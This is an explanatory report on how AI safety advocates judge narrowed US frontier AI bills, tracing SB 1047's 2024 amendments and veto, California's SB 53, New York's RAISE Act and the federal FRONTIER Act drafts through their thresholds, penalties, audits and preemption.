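# How AI safety advocates evaluate narrowed frontier AI safety legislation

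## What frontier AI safety bills do and how they are narrowed

Frontier AI safety bills put duties on the companies training the most capable AI models, to prevent disasters such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a model escaping its developer's control. American legislators have written them since 2024. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, while Congress is discussing several but has enacted none. Most of the bills have been narrowed. A governor may sign only if the legislature agrees to rewrite the bill afterwards, or a sponsor may raise the size a company must reach before any duty applies. Advocates of the original bill then have to decide whether to support the narrowed version, oppose it, or hold out for something stronger.

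### Who the advocates are

AI safety advocates include campaigners, lawyers, academics and some of the industry's staff. The series of bills began with California's SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, lists three outside sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group now called Encode AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's neural networks, also backed the bill. The analysis opens with a letter that current and former OpenAI employees released earlier that month. They wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and counted human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI.

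By 2026 the coalition was much wider. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, signed a letter to Senate leaders alongside Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute, the research group FAR.AI, and general-purpose organisations such as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies (ARI, 2026). Specialists do much of the close reading of drafts. They include the legal researchers at LawAI, who have gone through federal texts section by section, and METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities.

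The September letter sets out three minimum demands. Government should write binding safety standards, independent auditors should examine models whether or not the companies agree, and Congress should set a federal minimum that states may exceed. Some advocates support bills that do not meet all three. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, fails the third demand because it would stop states from adding certain new duties. Yet Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI developers, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, while asking for further improvements.

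### The parts of a frontier bill

The bills share several elements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds four that recur: a safety framework, its publication, assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the danger. Nearly all the rules it examined also require security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would have to copy to steal it.

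A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it handles catastrophic risk: which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, what precautions follow and who inside the company is responsible. California's 2025 law, SB 53, lets the developer decide most of what its framework contains. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, however, the commitments in a framework are legally binding, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of fines by committing to less.

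The framework covers a company's general practice, but each new model also needs a transparency report, which the industry calls a model card. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the basic report lists the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Only the bigger developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

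Incident reporting rules require developers to notify the government when something goes wrong, and the deadlines vary. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act has the same 24-hour rule but sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours. Whistleblower protections cover incidents and risks that a company keeps to itself. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who disclose catastrophic risks and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

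An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised in its framework, or judge whether the precautions are good enough. The second job is harder and needs far more access. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, includes both. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes an annual compliance audit for large developers and, for the very largest, an ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation.

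Only some of the bills tie penalties to the cost of developing the model. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of that cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that cost were $1 billion, the first fine could reach $100 million. SB 53 caps the fine for the same model at $1 million, or 0.1 percent of the cost. The FRONTIER Act also uses a $1 million figure but applies it per violation per day, so a violation lasting a month could bring $30 million in fines.

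The last part is a means of blocking or suspending a model. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for a limited time after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the current RAISE Act contain neither a release prohibition nor a suspension power.

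### How a bill gets smaller

Drafters can narrow a bill by exempting companies from it. SB 1047 covered operators of large computing clusters as well as developers, and required those operators to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The RAISE Act now applies only to developers, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* notes that it excludes companies that only host, license or build on other people's models. New York also deleted a clause on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A distilled model that needs fewer operations than the legal threshold is no longer covered, however capable it is. Legislators often present such narrowing as a strength. In the announcement by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER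 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, praised the act for "focusing only on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.

Coverage can also shrink after enactment. According to its summary, the FRONTIER Act gives a Commerce Department official power to raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them. By contrast, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, proposes that safety standards never fall below a level already set.

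Cuts to the harms a bill covers are harder to spot because they sit in the definitions. In the amended RAISE Act, theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody got hurt. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such condition for either harm. New York, like California, also counts a billion dollars of damage only if it arises from a "single incident". If a model carried out 200 unrelated thefts of ten million dollars each, none would reach that threshold, although the losses would total two billion dollars. The first federal draft of 2026 left out the words "single incident", as the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison *Frontier AI Goes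 Federal* points out, but the FRONTIER Act restored them.

The bills also differ in how strict their duties are. The strictest forbid releasing a model that is too dangerous. A milder law lets a regulator set minimum precautions, and a still milder one holds the developer to precautions it chooses itself. The weakest only require the developer to publish what it does. New York moved most of the way from the strictest kind to the weakest when it deleted its ban on unreasonably risky releases. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* gives the case for starting with weaker duties: publication builds up the evidence that later regulation will need, without freezing the technology in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act is a little stricter than a publication requirement, since the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary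 on the forum LessWrong, still describes it as "a visibility bill at heart".

A legislature can keep every duty in a bill but soften the penalties for violating them. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Its law starts on 1 January 2027, a year after California's. A bill may also restrict when the government can act. In October 2026, *Politico* published a federal draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under that limit, the government could not act against a careless developer whose models posed no such risk.

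Without an independent audit, a company is the main judge of its own compliance. New York dropped its requirement for an annual independent audit, and SB 53 as enacted does not require one either. Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have set up a licensing system for independent auditors, but the version that became law in 2026 directs a legislative commission to study the idea.

Amendments can also strengthen a bill. The committee that heard SB 1047 in June 2024 removed an exemption and added third-party audits from 2028. When New York's legislature cut the audit and the fines in the RAISE Act, it also added model cards, the 24-hour deadline and a register of large developers, and gave the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules. It also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50. Whether the RAISE Act was narrowed overall is therefore a matter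 of judgement. It seems to have been, because the amendments removed the parts that could restrain a developer directly, but an advocate who puts a high value on the new rulemaking power could reasonably think the balance is closer than the list of deletions suggests.

### The laws a bill displaces

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, needs separate treatment because it is not visible in the duties a bill imposes. A federal bill may require more of developers than SB 53 does and still leave the public less protected, if it cancels a stricter state law or prevents a state from passing one. Even a modest federal bill can only add protection if it displaces no state law. The signatories of the September letter had this in mind when they wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

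The scope of preemption has changed faster than anything else in the federal texts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act proposed preempting only new state duties in three fields: transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and incident reporting. The Act would also make its emergency order the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter *Transformer*, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's draft in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), writing that it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than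 it is today.

### Who is covered, in numbers

All of these bills start from the same threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators use computing power because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. In SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that began below the threshold can cross it afterwards.

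The second test has changed more. SB 1047 applied to a newly trained model only if the computing power used to train it also cost more than 100 million dollars at market prices. At the threshold of 10^26 operations, that is one dollar per 10^18 operations. If computing became cheaper than that, a model could pass the operations threshold and still fall below the cost threshold. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, for example, a model would need twice as many operations to be covered. The law would therefore have covered fewer models as prices fell, unless developers spent more. California and New York have since replaced the cost test with one based on company revenue. In both states, the heavier duties apply to a developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these two states' laws with Illinois's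 as one family built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Text | Basic coverage | Test for heavier duties | Harm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing cost, or heavy fine-tuning of such a model | None | Mass casualties, with no number given, or $500 million in damage |
| RAISE as signed, December 2025 | Model above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from one; developer above $5 million on one model and $100 million in all | None | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
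| SB 53, and RAISE as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million | Close to the state test | Close to the state figures, not limited to a single incident |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months. Very large: $5 billion and $10 billion | 50 or more people, or at least $1 billion, in a single incident |

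The casualty and damage figures, such as 50 deaths, define the kind of event whose risk a developer must assess, so a law applies before any such event happens. A framework must address any foreseeable and material risk that a model will cause such an event by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere does not count.

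Suppose a laboratory has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million. It had revenue of $200 million last year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. SB 1047 would have covered the laboratory in full. So would the first version of the RAISE Act, which would have required an annual audit and banned unreasonably risky releases.

Under the amended RAISE Act the laboratory passes the compute test and fails the revenue test. It must still publish the basic model card and report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It escapes everything else:

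- writing, publishing and following a safety framework, and reviewing it each year
- summarising its risk assessments, and the part outside evaluators played in them, in the model card
- sending the regulator a summary every three months of the risks from its own internal use of its models
- registering with the regulator and paying a share of its costs

The laboratory could release a model as powerful as any on the market without telling anyone whether it had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons. It would have to report any incident it discovered, but it would have no framework obliging it to look for incidents. If its revenue passed 500 million dollars during 2027, the heavier duties would begin only in 2028, because the threshold is based on revenue from the previous calendar year.

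The federal tiers would treat it much the same way, but for a different reason. Its revenue is well above the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 million dollars, but its spending is below the threshold of one billion. If it had spent 1.2 billion, it would owe a framework and an annual audit under federal law while remaining a small developer in New York. A research company with 20 million dollars in revenue and three billion in investors' money to spend stays out of the upper tiers everywhere, since the FRONTIER Act requires companies to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. The June draft would have left that company with no frontier duties. Revenue is a fair sign of whether a firm can afford compliance staff, but a weak sign of how dangerous its model is.

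### Where the bills stand

The state laws are settled for now, but the federal bills are still changing. *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the FRONTIER Act to the nearly 300-page Great American AI Act draft. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The thresholds given above for that bill date from July and may change. The same day, three other House members published an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). California is still deciding how to implement SB 53,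 according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026).

| Date | Text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | SB 1047, California | Dead: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| September 2025 | SB 53, California | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act, New York | Enacted; amended on 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
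| Spring 2026 | SB 315, Illinois | Enacted, as AEI confirmed in October |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act, federal | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act has taken over its frontier provisions |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, federal | Introduced in the House; not enacted; under revision |
| 16 October 2026 | Anthropic's draft, federal | Leaked discussion draft |
| 19 November 2026 | Updated FRONTIER Act, federal | Summary released, with full text promised |
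| 19 November 2026 | SAFE AI Act, federal | Outline released |

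## Punishing harm instead of preventing it: the amendments to California's SB 1047

SB 1047 had most of the provisions that later bills lacked: a ban on dangerous releases, mandatory audits and heavy fines for poor precautions. On 15 August 2024 its author, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, amended it, adopting many changes that Anthropic had requested. Under the most important change, the state could fine a developer only if a violation had already done harm or created an imminent danger. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill six weeks later.

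### The bill before the amendments

In the June version of the bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, a developer's duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety framework (a "safety and security protocol" in the bill). The framework had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe, and specify the tests that would provide this assurance and the conditions for a shutdown.

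More duties applied before release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe, install safeguards, and make sure investigators could trace the model's actions back to the model. From 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor. An earlier draft only required developers to "refrain" from unreasonably risky releases. The committee consulted a dictionary, decided that "refrain" might mean only trying not to, and changed the requirement to a plain prohibition.

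A new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, accredited the auditors, charged fees and, from 2027, adjusted the computing threshold. It would also have advised the attorney general on possible violations.

The attorney general could seek a large fine, set as a percentage of the model's development cost, from a developer with a hopeless testing plan even if no one had been harmed. But the attorney general could ask a judge to halt a model or order its weights deleted only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

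### Anthropic's alternative

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core" and cut most of the rest. The core was that developers should have a safety framework, be honest about it, and have a reason to make it work.

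Under Anthropic's plan, each developer would publish a framework and decide its contents. Before any harm, the state could act against a developer that failed to publish or follow its framework, lied about it, or had a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the framework. If it fell short of best practice and the shortfall had materially contributed to the disaster, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist had misused the model. Anthropic called this deterrence. It used the imminent-risk test again in its federal draft of October 2026.

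Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety framework, the industry's first, had taken months of effort from its chief executive, and the first product launch under it "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic thought a state agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse, and that the agency's mistakes would bind the whole industry. It argued that developers who had to pay for disasters would look for effective precautions on their own, and could change them as they learned.

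Anthropic also explained why a developer should be held responsible for a stranger's crime. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, no court blames the manufacturer, which had no realistic way of preventing it. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

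Many safety advocates accepted the premise about expertise but not the conclusion. Someone still has to judge whether a framework was good enough, and under Anthropic's plan a court would do that after a disaster. A judge may be harder for the industry to capture than an agency, but is no better informed about AI. Anthropic thought detailed rules might become sensible in two or three years, but a new agency can take that long to hire staff and learn its job, so a state that wanted competent rules by then had reason to start building the agency at once.

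Anthropic also argued that deterrence would appeal to sceptics, "who can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in". The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen found the line astonishing. If a sceptical developer turns out to be wrong, the consequences also fall on people who never agreed to take the risk. The Assembly committee had already quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

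### When the damage is larger than the company

Deterrence also fails if a company cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its next model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe that would do $400 billion of damage. Extra safety work would cost $300 million and cut the chance to 1 percent.

The work costs $300 million and reduces expected damage by 1 percent of $400 billion, or $4 billion, so from the public's point of view it is well worth doing. But the developer can never pay out more than its $10 billion, so the work saves it only 1 percent of that, or $100 million. If the developer cares only about money, it will skip the work.

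The developer would make the same decision whether the damage were $40 billion or $4 trillion, because it can lose only its own assets and others bear the rest. With these numbers, liability gives a developer enough reason to do the safety work only if it has more than $30 billion in assets and the victims are certain to win in court. Under Anthropic's plan, the victims would first have to prove that the framework was deficient and that the deficiency mattered. If they succeeded half the time, the developer would need more than $60 billion in assets for the safety work to be worth its cost.

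Fines that apply before any harm occurs may still be too small to make a developer do the safety work. If the model cost $1 billion to develop, the June bill allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. Even a developer certain to be caught would then face $200 million in combined fines and expected liability, which is less than the $300 million cost of the safety work. The work would be cheaper only for a repeat offender, whose fines alone could reach $300 million. The power to block a release is a much stronger incentive, because a company earns nothing from a model it cannot sell.

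Liability is more likely to work if small disasters come first. Developers would learn to take care from a series of billion-dollar accidents before anyone caused a $400 billion catastrophe. A legislature could also make developers carry insurance for more than their assets are worth, which would give insurers a reason to charge careless companies more. But insurers would have to know which precautions work, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them too. Whether someone considers deterrence enough therefore depends largely on whether they expect smaller accidents first. Anyone who thinks the first serious accident could be enormous, or could kill so many people that no payment could compensate for it, has little reason to rely on deterrence.

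### What changed on 15 August

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, listed the changes and the reasons for each in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He presented the changes as answering industry, academic and open-source critics while keeping the bill's purpose intact. This is a sponsor's account of its own concessions, but most of it matches the final text.

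**Fines.** After the amendments, the attorney general could seek the large fines only for a violation that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. This was the change Anthropic had wanted most. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), any death, bodily injury, theft or damage to property counted as harm, even if it fell short of a catastrophe. The amended bill went further than Anthropic had asked in one respect. Anthropic would have let the state punish a developer simply for publishing no framework, but the bill allowed no large fine for that unless it led to harm or an imminent risk.

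The amendments expanded the attorney general's power to seek injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The final text let the state seek one for any violation, while the June version had required harm or an imminent threat. Calvin said this simplified the bill and brought it closer to ordinary California law, under which a judge grants an injunction only if the wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. The final text no longer named shutdown and deletion as remedies, but a judge could still order any relief that seemed appropriate.

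If a developer were about to release a powerful model after weak testing, with no sign of immediate danger, the June version of the bill would have let the state fine the developer but not block the release. By the end of August, the bill would instead have let the state ask a judge to block the release, but no longer allowed a fine. If blocking a release is the stronger incentive, the amendments weakened the bill less than they appeared to.

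The bill's text contradicts some contemporary accounts of the amendments. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group, thought that even injunctions would be unavailable until one had occurred.

The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked. Wiener told KQED that the changes were largely meant to help the bill with lawmakers and the governor at a time of severe budget deficits. The existing Government Operations Agency took over from the division the jobs of updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The amendments kept the supervising board and expanded it from five members to nine, with seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity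 and AI safety. Advocates lost a dedicated staff that would have read every developer's certification and referred suspected violations to the attorney general. Anthropic had wanted the agency to be able to raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and the final text allowed both.

The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that it would not happen. Anthropic had objected to the old wording. Calvin called the change a clarification, since courts use reasonable care throughout negligence law and nobody can foresee everything a model might do. It also weakened the standard, because a developer can take reasonable care and still be unable to assure anyone that its model is safe. The bill directed courts to consider the quality of the developer's framework, how faithfully the developer had followed it,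 and how the framework compared with those of similar companies. With these factors, the bill adopted the core of Anthropic's deterrence plan. Comparing developers with their competitors penalizes one that lags behind, but if the whole industry is careless, the comparison makes carelessness look normal.

The amendments strengthened the bill's audit and publication requirements. The state would write binding rules for auditors instead of only offering guidance, and could fine an auditor who knowingly misrepresented a developer's compliance. Developers would have to publish their frameworks and audit reports, with redactions, and give the attorney general the full versions on request. Anthropic had asked for published frameworks but not for stricter audits. The start of mandatory audits had also moved up since June, from 2028 to 2026. But a developer no longer needed an auditor's certificate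 before release. It had to hire an auditor every year, but it did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The remaining changes were smaller.

| Change | Who had pressed for it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance statements no longer made under penalty of perjury | Anthropic and industry groups | Little lost, in Calvin's view, because existing law covers false documents sent to a public agency |
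| Developers record specific tests before release, not before training | Anthropic, which said nobody could list every test before a training run lasting months | A practical correction |
| Uniform price lists for models and computing dropped | Anthropic, start-ups and larger companies | No loss for safety |
| Nobody who spends under $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model counts as its developer | Anthropic and open-source developers | Narrower coverage, permanently |
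| Contractors may use the developer's whistleblowing channel and need not build their own | Anthropic, which wanted contractors left out altogether | Less paperwork; contractors' staff keep their protection |
| The exception for public information covers only what an ordinary person could find | The Assembly committee, which had called the old exception imperfect | Stronger: piecing together a weapon from obscure virology papers would count as a harm |
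| Developers answer only for harms that their model caused or materially enabled | Critics of liability for other people's uses | A clarification, according to Calvin |

Wiener also turned down several of Anthropic's requests. The bill kept the customer checks for large computing providers and the catch-all clause for other grave harms in its definition of catastrophe. Developers still had to report an incident within 72 hours, although Anthropic had wanted 15 days. A year later, SB 53 set the deadline at 15 days.

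### Advocates' verdicts on the amended bill

None of the three sponsors withdrew. When the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, Teri Olle called the vote "a watershed moment" in Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). Wiener told KQED that he was not interested in a symbolic bill and would refuse amendments that made it weak.

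The scientists who backed the bill had left themselves less room to accept cuts. On 7 August, a week before the amendments, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. If taken literally, that meant any cut would leave the bill below the minimum. Yet Bengio still supported it at the end of the month, as did former OpenAI employees turned whistleblowers, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's*. Either the scientists thought the amendments spared the essentials, or they preferred a bill below their minimum to no bill at all.

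Cohen, who had been very critical of Anthropic's letter, was fairly relaxed about the new limit on fines. He expected company lawyers to frighten most developers into complying anyway. That is plausible for a large company with a cautious legal department, but less so for a developer competing closely with rivals, whose lawyers could point out that nobody would be fined for a weak framework unless something went wrong.

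He was more concerned about what Anthropic would do next. If the company still opposed the bill, he argued, its own good behaviour would make no difference, because the danger would come from less careful developers. Other critics of the July letter had been unsure whether even the original bill would do good. They expected that Anthropic's full list of changes would have greatly reduced the law's effects, good or bad, and some would have preferred to accept the risks of the new regulator.

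Consumer Watchdog, citing TechCrunch, reported that the bill's basic framework of holding developers liable for catastrophes was still intact. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI policy, considered the bill modest and its core sound. His *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* summed up most of its demands as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". That describes the framework duties well but understates the release ban, which would have applied regardless of what a company's policy permitted.

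### Anthropic's second letter

On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed (Anthropic, 2024). He said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". He did not explicitly ask Newsom to sign it.

Amodei listed three benefits. Every frontier developer would have to adopt a safety framework and be honest about it, at a time when some had none and no rule stopped others from misleading the public. Linking liability to the framework's quality would give developers a reason to write a good one. The requirement and the liability link would both push companies to invest in research on reducing risk as well as in more capable models.

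He worried mostly about the pre-harm enforcement that remained in the bill. Auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the vague duty of reasonable care, under rules written by a state agency. This might produce a healthy auditing profession or audits that missed what mattered for safety. The attorney general could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred, which Amodei called "a vector for overreach". He also repeated the objections to customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and broad whistleblower protection, but thought a sensible government could keep these burdens manageable.

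Amodei would have preferred federal regulation, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He also warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He thought the law also needed a stronger incentive, such as liability or regulation of insurance.

### The veto

The legislature finished its work on 29 August. A month later Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, returned the bill unsigned.

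Newsom's first reason for vetoing the bill was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that regulating the big ones could give the public "a false sense of security". This objection had some merit. Starting in 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost requirement, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less to train. But fixing this would have meant regulating smaller models too, and such a bill would have been harder on developers than the one he rejected.

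Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied the same strict standards to a large model doing something trivial as to one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He was objecting to the bill's whole design. SB 1047 regulated models because a model capable of helping to build a weapon is dangerous whatever its developer intended, and rules for hospitals or banks would not address that danger.

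Finally, he wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not say which part of the bill lacked such evidence, or how much would have been enough. He also wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action" and that safety protocols had to be adopted, so he did not side with those who would leave everything to liability.

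Wiener and the sponsors responded the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). Wiener said that the governor's objections amounted to the bill going both too far and not far enough, and that he would have welcomed them "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". If that is accurate, the sponsors spent the summer negotiating with companies while the governor, the only person who could veto the bill, did not share his objections. Olle blamed the influence of a rich industry.

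### What the concessions bought

Anthropic had refused to support the bill but now cautiously approved of it, which allowed the sponsors to say that a leading developer thought the bill good on balance. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, came to support it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said the amendments went further towards addressing his main concerns.

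The amendments changed few minds in the rest of the industry. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, OpenAI, Meta, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. A coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, conceded that the amendments addressed perjury and the timing of tests but said they missed "the vast majority of the bill's core concerns". The *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto a week after the changes. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and investor, told KQED that "a bad bill is better than a very bad bill", but still opposed it. Many of these critics objected to any regulation of models, or to a state doing it, so changing the fines could not have satisfied them.

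The amendments did little to win over politicians either. In a letter of 19 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress acknowledged that the bill had improved but still found "substantial problems" in its basic construction. Opposition also grew in the state Senate, which had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* records that senators approved the amended version by 30 to 9. The companies' summer campaign probably caused the extra opposition. The amendments can hardly have done so, since they made the bill milder, and without them it might have lost more votes.

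Newsom's veto message shows that the sponsors had narrowed the bill to meet other people's objections. They had given up a dedicated regulator and fines for violations that caused no harm, but he complained about neither. He objected to the bill's size thresholds and its neglect of how people use a model, which the amendments had left almost unchanged. The veto does not show that the sponsors should have kept the stricter June version, because nothing in the message suggests that he would have signed it.

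Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 may not have been the decisive ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which also puts its main duties on large companies. If he had objected to any bill that focused on the biggest developers, he should have vetoed that one too. SB 53 differs more clearly in having no release ban and no mandatory audit, both of which had survived the August amendments to SB 1047. It is therefore likely that SB 1047 still required too much for him and that he would have signed it only after much deeper cuts.

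SB 53 grew out of a working group that Newsom convened after the veto, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anthropic endorsed SB 53, contrasting it with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This was harsher than its judgement of SB 1047 in 2024, when Amodei told Newsom that the bill left the details of the frameworks to the companies. SB 53 came close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024, but it left out the special liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

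## Disclosure instead of rules of conduct: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

On 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires each large developer to follow a safety framework that it writes itself. New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after lawmakers agreed to replace most of it with California's text.

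### How disclosure should work and where it can fail

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the enacted law, lists ten topics that a safety framework must cover, including the developer's use of outside assessors and the risks of models it uses only internally. The law sets no standard for any of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could write that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply.

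A developer can also withdraw a commitment in its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On that wording, it could drop a safeguard, release a model without it the next day and publish the new framework four weeks later, as long as it made no misleading statements in the meantime.

A company can be fined for breaking a promise that is still in effect, but only if someone notices. The law provides for no inspections, so Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 1047 would have let the state review the redacted passages, but SB 53 does not.

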